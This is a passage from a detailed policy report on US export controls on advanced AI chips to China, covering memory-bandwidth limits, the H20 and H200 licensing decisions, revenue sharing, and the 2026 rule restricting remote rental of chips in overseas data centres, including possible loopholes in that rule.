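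The main security objection is to features that can switch a chip off. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that building a "kill switch" into its chips would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. Chinese regulators had questioned the company a few days earlier about alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, so it could also lose customers over the issue. The delay-check design by Rajaraman and colleagues includes a kill switch, although a delay check doesn't need one. The chip can calculate only while it holds a short-lived permission, which the verifier renews after each successful check. If someone jammed the radio link at a compliant data centre, its chips would stop when their permissions ran out.

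Nvidia has chosen a milder approach, with optional tracking software that customers can install. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator can also disable or remove it. A smuggler would have every reason to do so, though honest owners would probably leave it on. A missing signal would be suspicious only if owners were required to keep sending it.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 paper still describes it as under consideration. To become law, it would need to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president.

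The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date it becomes law and does not specifically require signal delay. This allows better methods, but chip companies and BIS could disagree about whether software that a customer can remove is good enough.

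## Memory limits and rules for named chips (December 2024 to 2026)

Until December 2024, US limits on AI chips applied to how fast a chip could calculate or exchange data with other chips. The H20 met those limits with less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, but it had faster memory. BIS then began to control memory, first as a separate product and, from April 2025, as a feature of the processor attached to it. In the same period, the government wrote rules for particular chips and asked for a share of the revenue from their sale.

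### What memory bandwidth decides

A chip must read a language model's parameters from memory to generate each new token, and the H20 can do this faster than the H100. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, according to AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory*, so the chip can read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times a second. The H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, enough to read the model 57 times. With a single user, the H20 therefore generates tokens 19 percent faster.

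A chip that serves several users can read the model from memory once for all of them, so its calculation speed starts to matter. If the model has one byte per parameter, each token takes about 140 billion operations. However fast its memory is, the H20 can produce at most about 2,100 tokens a second, compared with about 14,100 for the H100.

| Users at once | H20, tokens a second in total | H100, tokens a second in total |
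|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 |
| 256 | 2,110 | 12,250 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. These figures are theoretical ceilings and leave out the memory traffic from rereading each user's conversation, which would move the crossover in the H20's favour. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) put the H20's advantage at inference at 20 percent, almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' memory speeds. That figure fits work limited by memory speed, but on a busy server the H100 could be faster.

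Inference had also become part of building models. IFP explains that developers use it to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also use a lot of computing power to reason before they answer. A chip that was poor at conventional training could therefore still help a Chinese company produce a better model. By IFP's count, China already had about a million H20s, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more for $16 billion.

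### Controlling the memory separately

BIS first went after the memory itself. Its rule of 2 December 2024, which companies had to follow from 31 December, added a paragraph c to ECCN 3A090 for high-bandwidth memory. The paragraph covers memory with a density above 2, where

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes a second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

AnandTech reports that Micron, a US memory maker, had designed a stack with a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes a second. If the stack covers 120 square millimetres, its density is 10. Conventional memory, which CSIS says runs at 25 gigabytes a second, would have a density of about 0.2 over the same area. A maker would have to cut the Micron stack's speed by four-fifths to get under the limit, so reducing performance to avoid the controls is much less attractive than it was with processors. A new License Exception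 HBM relaxes the requirement for some memory with a density below 3.3, subject to conditions on who buys it and who packages it.

The control restricted memory, a component Huawei was short of. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could have 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. The Ascend 910C uses two dies, so Huawei would have had enough processors for 750,000. The shortage would have come sooner if the plan for the control had stayed secret. According to IFP, it leaked nearly six months before the rule, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply of memory.

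BIS's control on HBM excluded memory already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. An exporter needed a licence to send China a stack of HBM on its own, but not to send the same kind of stack inside an H20. Processors had their own paragraphs in 3A090, which gave the exclusion some logic, but those paragraphs didn't measure memory, so exporters could send China a weak processor packaged with very good memory.

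The processor packaged with the memory didn't have to be useful. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that a supplier was attaching HBM to a cheap logic die with weak solder, so that a buyer in China could detach the memory and put it beside a better processor. Whether this was avoidance or evasion depends on whether a package with such a cheap die really counted as a processor, and on what the seller knew.

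IFP suggested two fixes. BIS could control any data-centre AI chip packaged with memory that would need a licence if exported separately, which would reuse an existing definition. Or it could add memory bandwidth to the limits for processors, which would let officials set a threshold and change it later. The first option would have covered the cheap carriers as well as the H20, provided BIS did not let the supplier describe the carrier as something other than an AI chip. It would have missed a chip that got its bandwidth from another kind of memory.

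### The letters of April 2025

BIS took the second route, but by letter. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The letter thus combined a named product, which left no doubt about the H20, with a description meant to cover its replacement.

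The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP calculated that a site with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as a supercomputer, so the three buyers would have needed almost 500 separate sites to use their order lawfully. IFP later described the government's notice as confirming that H20 exports violated the supercomputer control. Nvidia, however, described only a risk, which is enough for BIS to issue an is-informed letter without proving that anyone had built such a supercomputer.

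AMD needed licences for its MI308, a similar product for China. Intel told Chinese customers that it would need one for any chip that reached one of three limits, according to the *Financial Times*:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes a second
- a total of 1,700 for the two together

The H20's memory is nearly three times as fast as the first limit allows. The third limit would catch a chip designed to stay just below each of the others. By September, Nvidia had a new product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory. Reuters reported its memory bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes a second.

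That is 2 gigabytes a second below the limit, so the letter's description of covered chips had the same weakness as the published thresholds. Still, the new chip had about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth. The letter greatly reduced what Nvidia could sell, and it didn't take the year that BIS had needed to replace the October 2022 test.

It was also expensive for Nvidia, which expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments. The charge came to $4.5 billion because the company could reuse some materials. AMD warned of a charge of up to $800 million. A chip made only for China is hard to sell elsewhere once the government closes that market, so a chipmaker planning another one has to allow for that risk.

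### Charging for permission

The strict form of the control lasted about three months. Wccftech reported that in July 2025 Nvidia applied to resume H20 sales and said officials had assured it of licences. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, demanded an explanation from the Commerce Department, arguing that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek.

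In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 to China. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The payment also doesn't reduce the risk that justified the licence requirement, because a Chinese supercomputer built from H20s is just as powerful with it, and it gives officials a reason to approve more sales.

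Little money came of it. Chinese regulators discouraged purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

President Trump then approved a much better chip. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts. This time the government collected the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, the 25 percent tariff applied when eligible chips entered the United States on their way to China. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* attributes the 25 percent charge to BIS's January rule, but the rule does not mention it. The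 rule does ensure that the chips pass through the United States, since only exports from there qualify for the new treatment. Chips sent straight from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial.

### The January 2026 rule

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule effective 15 January 2026, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth total includes every kind of memory, whether or not it sits in the same package, so graphics memory used in place of HBM still counts.

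| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B30A (proposed) | 30,000 | 4,000 | No |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 is an H100 with better memory, and it is about a quarter below each limit. AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, is less than half a percent below the TPP limit and 8 percent below the memory limit. BIS names both chips as examples. It evidently set the TPP limit at 21,000 to admit the MI325X, since 16,000 would have been enough for the H200. The old threshold of 4,800 was similarly based on the A100.

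An application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also supplies a set of certifications and supporting evidence.

- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take factory capacity from chips of the same or a better grade meant for American users.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product's launch.
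- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no financial stake in the sale, must test every shipment there. It may test a sample, which it chooses itself.
- The buyer must not be a military user or have a forbidden use, and must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

The 50 percent cap is the most original part. The rule text measures it in total TPP and the explanation measures it in units, but these are equivalent for a single model. Because the cap is half of American sales, it would be zero for a chip designed and sold only for China. A maker therefore couldn't export another chip like the H20, with a TPP of 20,999, without first selling it to American customers.

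BIS's summary limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, but the amended regulations don't contain that condition. A company that launched a suitable chip in 2027 and found American buyers for it could argue that the regulations cover the chip, and BIS could use its discretion to refuse.

The promise about factory capacity is harder to check. IFP wrote in 2025 that several customers were waiting for every chip Nvidia could produce. If that is still true, almost any new H200 for China uses capacity that could have served an American buyer. Nvidia could then honestly certify only chips already in stock or chips that Americans no longer wanted. The rule says only that BIS will confirm certifications by methods it considers appropriate.

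The new policy covers users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial, even though American inspectors might find that site easier to visit.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The figures come from licensing records released by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

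All four are on a Pentagon list of companies it considers linked to China's military, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Business Today reports that Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but that the Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew them, and did not list them again until June, after BIS had decided. The January rule excludes military users as the EAR defines them and does not refer to the Pentagon's list. Commerce could therefore approve a sale to Tencent without breaking its own rule, even though BIS justifies the control by the needs of the Chinese military.

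BIS refused or left unapproved many of the chips that companies requested. Alibaba, for example, asked for about 950,000, more than twelve times what it received. But case-by-case review works only if reviewers have enough time and independence, and the quality of these reviews is in doubt. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a *New York Times* investigation of one approved company, New Matrix, whose registered office near Beijing turned out to be empty. Its owners have ties to a private equity firm under US trade restrictions, and two analysts thought it might be a front. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

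Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. China first approved imports in August, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland.

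Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

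These numbers are hard to reconcile. IFP puts the 2025 price of one H200 at $40,000 to $55,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy between 44,000 and 60,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost at least $24 billion. Most of the chips in Hong Kong therefore can't be part of the reported sales for that quarter. Nvidia may not have counted them as sold yet, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

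### Naming a chip or setting a limit

A rule that names a product is quick to write and easy to obey. Nvidia's lawyers didn't need to calculate anything to know that the April letter covered the H20. Chipmakers have escaped numerical limits by trimming a chip's specifications, which doesn't work when the rule names the chip. But the maker can still redesign the chip and rename it. Officials therefore have to add "and anything equivalent", and they then need numbers to define what is equivalent.

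Rules that name specific chips also go out of date. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill that Mast introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block sales of AI chips to adversaries. The draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). By the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 2 in January 2026, the bill also included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Nvidia has since introduced Blackwell's better successor, Vera Rubin, which a ban on Blackwell alone would not cover, although the bill's general benchmark would.

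The other danger is lobbying, because a company has much more to gain from an exception for its own chip than from a small change in a general formula. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But officials can hide the same favour in a formula. The January rule would apply to any company's chip, yet its limits fit the H200 and the MI325X so closely that it almost names them. If officials mean to approve those two chips, naming them at least lets outsiders see who benefits and ask why.

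Controls that name a specific chip are probably best used temporarily. BIS can stop exports of a particular chip by letter while it works out a general limit, then let the letter lapse when the limit takes effect. BIS sent such letters in April 2025 but did not follow them with a general limit that year. The letters had introduced memory bandwidth as a measure, and BIS next used it to decide which chips qualified for easier treatment.

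### Half a chip at half the price

A limit on each chip can't stop a buyer from combining more chips, and the proposed B30A shows that doing so might cost little extra. Nvidia's B300 contains two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A, which Nvidia wanted to sell to China, would reportedly have one die and four stacks, and so half the performance. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out that it would also cost about half as much. At the reported prices of $53,000 for the B300 and $22,500 for the B30A, the B30A would be slightly cheaper for the same computing power.

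A buyer could therefore use two B30As in place of each B300 and pay extra only for the equipment around them. IFP estimates these costs for two clusters with equal peak performance. The smaller chips need twice as much networking equipment. Their servers cost 1.1 times as much in total, because each costs 55 percent of a B300 server and the buyer needs two. Energy costs about 0.8 times as much. IFP takes servers as 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking as 19 percent and energy as 10 percent, so

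relative cost = 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

The Chinese cluster would cost roughly a quarter more, which IFP thinks state subsidies could easily cover. Nvidia had published no specifications for the B30A, so some inputs, such as a server's power draw, are guesses based on earlier chips, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact premium. A limit on each chip raises the cost of computing only if the permitted chip is worse value for money, and the maker sets the price. The H20 was poor value for calculation because it used nearly as much silicon as the much faster H100, while cutting the chip in half to make the B30A wastes no silicon.

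Trump declined to allow the B30A, and the chip's TPP of 30,000 puts it outside the January limits. But a lower limit on each chip would only lead makers to sell smaller chips. The rule's 50 percent cap is better because, like the Diffusion Rule's national caps, it limits total computing power. Its weakness is that it applies to each product separately, so a maker with several eligible products gets an allowance for each. The total also grows with American sales, regardless of China's computing needs or military plans.

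IFP also estimated how B30A sales would affect the American lead. With all exports banned and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. If Nvidia sold China 26 percent of its planned output, the ratio would fall to 4 or less. IFP expects smuggling if enforcement stays weak, and in that case a ban would leave a ratio of about 12, which is still three times the ratio with B30A sales.

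### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that China will have AI chips either way, and that the United States is better off if they are American. Chinese firms that buy Nvidia's chips also write software for them, which makes switching to Huawei harder. In his view, sales fund Nvidia's research, while a ban would give Huawei a protected home market and the revenue to improve. In written remarks to Congress this week, he said the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He accepts that national security should set some boundaries. He also has a financial interest in the Chinese market, which he has valued at $50 billion.

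Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, replied in January that China is determined to build its own chip industry and cannot be made "addicted" to American chips. He thinks sales just help China through the years when it can't make enough chips of its own. IFP similarly argues that a ban does not win Huawei many extra sales until it can produce more, because it already sells everything it can produce.

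In an estimate for CFR, McGuire assumes that Nvidia sends China 3 million H200s in 2026, and finds that China would gain more AI computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Even his deliberately generous figures for Huawei suggest that a lack of factory capacity limits the company much more than a lack of customers does. This weakens Huang's case for the next few years, but the case is harder to dismiss in the longer term, because revenue lost today could matter once Chinese factories can expand.

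The 3 million figure was close to what companies asked for, but the January rule makes sales on that scale almost impossible. Under the 50 percent cap, Nvidia would first have to sell 6 million H200s to American customers. It made 4 to 5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025, and about 80 percent of those were Blackwells. McGuire estimates that Huawei's 910C has 80 percent of an H200's computing power, so the 879,000 H200s that BIS did approve would equal about 1.1 million 910Cs, more than his central estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2026.

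Both sides expected China to buy. IFP thought Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's weaker chips would soon end or narrow, and McGuire said they were almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But when China got access to the H200, Beijing restricted that too, even though Chinese companies wanted far more than they received. This counts against Huang's hope of lasting Chinese dependence, since Beijing seems willing to accept a shortage to avoid it. Much of the computing power McGuire feared was also still in Hong Kong in November, kept out of mainland China by Chinese import controls.

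## Renting the chips instead of buying them (2023 to November 2026)

A Chinese company can send its program and data to a data centre in Malaysia, run the job on chips that another company owns there, and download the results. Because the chips stay in Malaysia, the company needs neither an American licence for exports to China nor Beijing's permission to import. Renting could also be much cheaper. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally but about $2.8 million in China in October 2026.

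For years BIS told companies that such rentals were outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The EAR apply to goods, software and technology sent abroad. BIS said that a company renting out computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS took the same view of software that foreigners used on an American server, as long as they couldn't download the code.

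The opinions suited ordinary cloud computing, in which a customer rents a few machines to run a website or payroll. They work poorly for AI because a developer wants a chip's calculations and has little use for the chip itself.

Renting out chips leaves the United States with more control than selling them. An operator can refuse a suspicious customer or end a contract, whereas nobody can recall a chip from a data centre in China. Using that control requires someone to check who the customers are.

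### Southeast Asia and Megaspeed

As BIS tightened its controls on sales to China, Southeast Asia imported more chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). Smugglers may have sent some of these chips on to China, but renting gave companies a legal reason to keep them in the region. In an interview for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says that companies in the region could lawfully buy advanced chips and rent them to Chinese firms.

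The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. There is no official figure because Malaysia did not require data centres to disclose their end users.

The best-known company in this trade is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing firm and Nvidia customer. US authorities are investigating whether it helped others get round the chip controls, and Malaysia is investigating its local subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Megaspeed denies the allegations, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed officer whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang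 disputes that suspicion. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

Under BIS's opinions, it looked legal for a company like Megaspeed to keep chips in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers, but sending the chips to China without a licence would be evasion.

### Chips "for an entity" in China

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control that later became central to the dispute over renting. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This covers, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which could otherwise have bought H100s that its parent couldn't.

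The control took effect on 17 November 2023, but its status became uncertain in 2025. In January, the Diffusion Rule moved the control's requirement for the most tightly controlled chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, where it became part of a new worldwide licence requirement. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. An exporter could therefore argue that BIS had also stopped enforcing the requirement for overseas subsidiaries. The opposing argument was that BIS had given up only what the Diffusion Rule added, and this requirement was older.

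Some lawyers took the second view from the start. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, from May 2025, lists companies with a parent in China among the buyers that still needed a licence worldwide. But enough exporters asked that BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* on 31 May 2026. It confirms that BIS still required licences for these subsidiaries, because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule.

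The guidance also let "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise followed the EAR keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. The permission didn't mention renting, but it spared operators who had bought chips during the year of doubt from having to switch them off.

### Early attempts to restrict renting

BIS acknowledged the rental problem in October 2023 but did not address it for the chip trade as a whole until May 2025, in a policy statement that Mondaq summarises. The statement made it a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence uses to supply chips to a cloud company that would train AI models for a company headquartered in China. A foreign company that trained a model that could support such uses also risked being added to the Entity List. This discouraged the most dangerous uses, but a seller who checked and found that the model was an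 ordinary commercial chatbot could still supply the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on the H200 made screening remote users a condition of sale, but only for a narrow group of chips going to China.

That month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). According to WilmerHale, Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's power to cover foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services, and BIS supported it. By mid-November, more than ten months later, the Senate still had not passed the bill, and BIS then issued its own rule without it.

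### Section 744.24, step by step

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. BIS said in the announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The term covers more than machines smarter than people. For example, the rule classes software that recommends products to shoppers as an "SI tool". BIS left the technical limits for controlled chips unchanged.

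The new control is section 744.24. Before shipping, a seller has to work through these questions:

1. **Is the item covered?** The control applies to advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
2. **Is the item going to a data centre outside the United States?** The country doesn't matter.
3. **Whom does the data centre serve?** The control applies if the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5.
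4. **Does the seller know this?** As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the seller needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply. American cloud companies are not exempt either, so an American firm's data centre in Singapore is subject to the same limit as a local one.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them come to 11,984,824, just below the limit, and 758 come to 12,000,656. The National Law Review works out the equivalents for other hardware:

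| Hardware | TPP of each | Most that can stay within the limit | Fewest that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack, with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |

Four GB200 racks come to about 10.4 million and five to about 13 million. An operator that rents by the chip could add 45 chips from the fifth rack and stay within the limit.

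The 758 H100s are a small amount of computing power by industry standards, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy every year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but these chips and their servers draw only about 1 megawatt.

Still, a developer can do useful work below the limit. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model had 2.7 times the permitted TPP. On 757 H100s, the most the limit permits, the same run would take about five months instead of two at the same efficiency. But DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, and matching the best models of 2026 would take far more computing power.

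TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, so the limit doesn't depend on the length of a rental. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for a year without triggering section 744.24. If it rented 1,514 for one month, the data centre's supplier would need a licence, even though the company would get only a sixth as much computing.

The count appears to add together all the Chinese companies that a data centre serves. If so, a customer gains nothing by splitting its rental among several shell companies at the same site, a tactic that could have worked under the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders.

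### When the use changes after the sale

A rule that applied only on the day of shipment would be easy to avoid. A data centre could import chips to serve Thai banks and later rent them to a Chinese AI developer. BIS therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", which the EAR already regulate. The operator needs a licence before it starts the new service, even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner.

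The duty applies to anyone who has the chips, including a company that bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export. Sellers must also warn their customers about the duty, as the National Law Review explains.

BIS also removed the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content. A server builder in Taiwan can't use it here if it has reason to know that the server will go to a forbidden use, no matter how small a share of the server the controlled chips make up.

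Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests the main sanction is the loss of new chips, and WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. An operator planning to expand has good reason to comply, but one that already has all the chips it wants may risk operating without a licence.

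### Knowing the customer's customers

Chip sellers usually deal with the data centre, not the customers who rent from it. Under the new rule, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give that information to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

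Holland & Knight says this appears to go beyond the usual question of who the ultimate parent is. A Chinese developer could sell most of its Singapore business to a friendly local investor and keep control through contracts. The local company would then have no Chinese parent on paper, but the checks should still reveal the relationship. BIS says it included control to stop companies from using restructurings and spin-offs to avoid the rule.

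If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. As with the foundry rule, BIS has shifted the burden of proof. Previously, a seller had little reason to ask questions whose answers might lose it a sale.

Many honest operators will struggle to answer. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), says that most Malaysian operators have promised their clients confidentiality. In colocation, where the operator supplies the building and electricity and the tenant brings its own chips, the operator may not know who ultimately uses them. It can ask its tenant, but the tenant may have to ask a reseller of computing power.

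### The exemption for recommendations

Section 744.24 exempts computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system may only "rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services, or content" based on things like a user's past behaviour. Online shops and social media companies run many such systems. The exemption lets Chinese companies keep using rented chips for work that BIS considers harmless.

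According to Greenberg Traurig, the exemption excludes any system that generates new text, images, video or software, even if the system also makes recommendations. A shop that uses AI to choose which shoes to show a customer can qualify, but not if the same system also writes a description of the shoes.

The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can do either job. An operator that rents out whole machines may not be able to see what software the customer runs. The customer could rank videos during the day and break the rule by training a language model at night, and the operator might notice only a change in electricity use or network traffic.

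### Three possible ways round the rule

**Splitting rentals among operators.** The 12 million limit applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The links can be physical or digital, so an operator can't avoid the limit by putting half of its chips in another city and running both sites as one.

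The definition doesn't combine the computing power of data centres that serve the same customer. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators whose networks aren't connected. Each operator would stay below the limit, but the developer would have 7,500 chips with a total of about 119 million TPP, nearly ten times the limit.

The developer couldn't easily train one large model this way, because the chips would have to exchange results over slow connections between sites. If it built software to run all ten sites as one system, BIS could argue that it had linked them. But developers also have plenty of work for which ten separate rentals are nearly as good as one large rental, because the work needs no link between sites. This includes running copies of a finished model, testing ideas on small models and generating training data.

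The definition may also have a gap because it joins its three functions with "and". An operator whose sites share work but don't replicate data could argue that the sites aren't linked. BIS can answer such arguments by sending the operator an is-informed letter, which the rule specifically allows.

Section 744.24 appears not to cover computing power rented in US data centres, and the National Law Review concludes that it doesn't. The section applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip that goes from a US factory or port to a data centre in Virginia has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, although a provider would need one to supply it with 758 in Malaysia.

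The distinction makes little sense as a way to limit China's computing power but more as a way to supervise its use, since American officials can demand records from a company in Virginia far more easily than from one in Malaysia. It also reflects the limited reach of an export law that the Remote Access Security Act would have expanded.

**Working through a non-Chinese developer.** Suppose a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s and trains a model for a client in Shanghai. The data centre's customer is Singaporean, but the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies. According to BIS's explanation of the rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, "for" covers a customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides models to one. The arrangement therefore needs a licence if the seller or operator has reason to know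 about it.

The phrase about providing models could cover much more than BIS intends. If a French developer trains a model in Norway and sells access to companies around the world, including a few in China, a literal reading of the explanation could make the Norwegian data centre subject to the rule. It is also unclear whether publishing a model for anyone to download counts as providing it to Chinese companies. The same rule repealed the control on exporting the weights of advanced models, so the developer might be free to send the model to China even though its data centre needed a licence for the chips that trained it.

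### Has majority rental needed a licence since 2023?

Section 744.24 applies from November 2026, but BIS also reinterpreted the older control in section 744.23. When explaining the new rule, BIS wrote that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments whose final recipient or end user is a Chinese company, because "for an entity" also means on behalf of one. Its examples are a Chinese company that buys the chips, directly or indirectly, and one that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of its total computing power. BIS tells companies that have broken this requirement to disclose the violation.

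The 50 percent test closes some of the gaps in the 12 million limit. The two controls together give these results for a data centre outside the United States:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | Over 12 million TPP? | One company above 50%? | Licence under these controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
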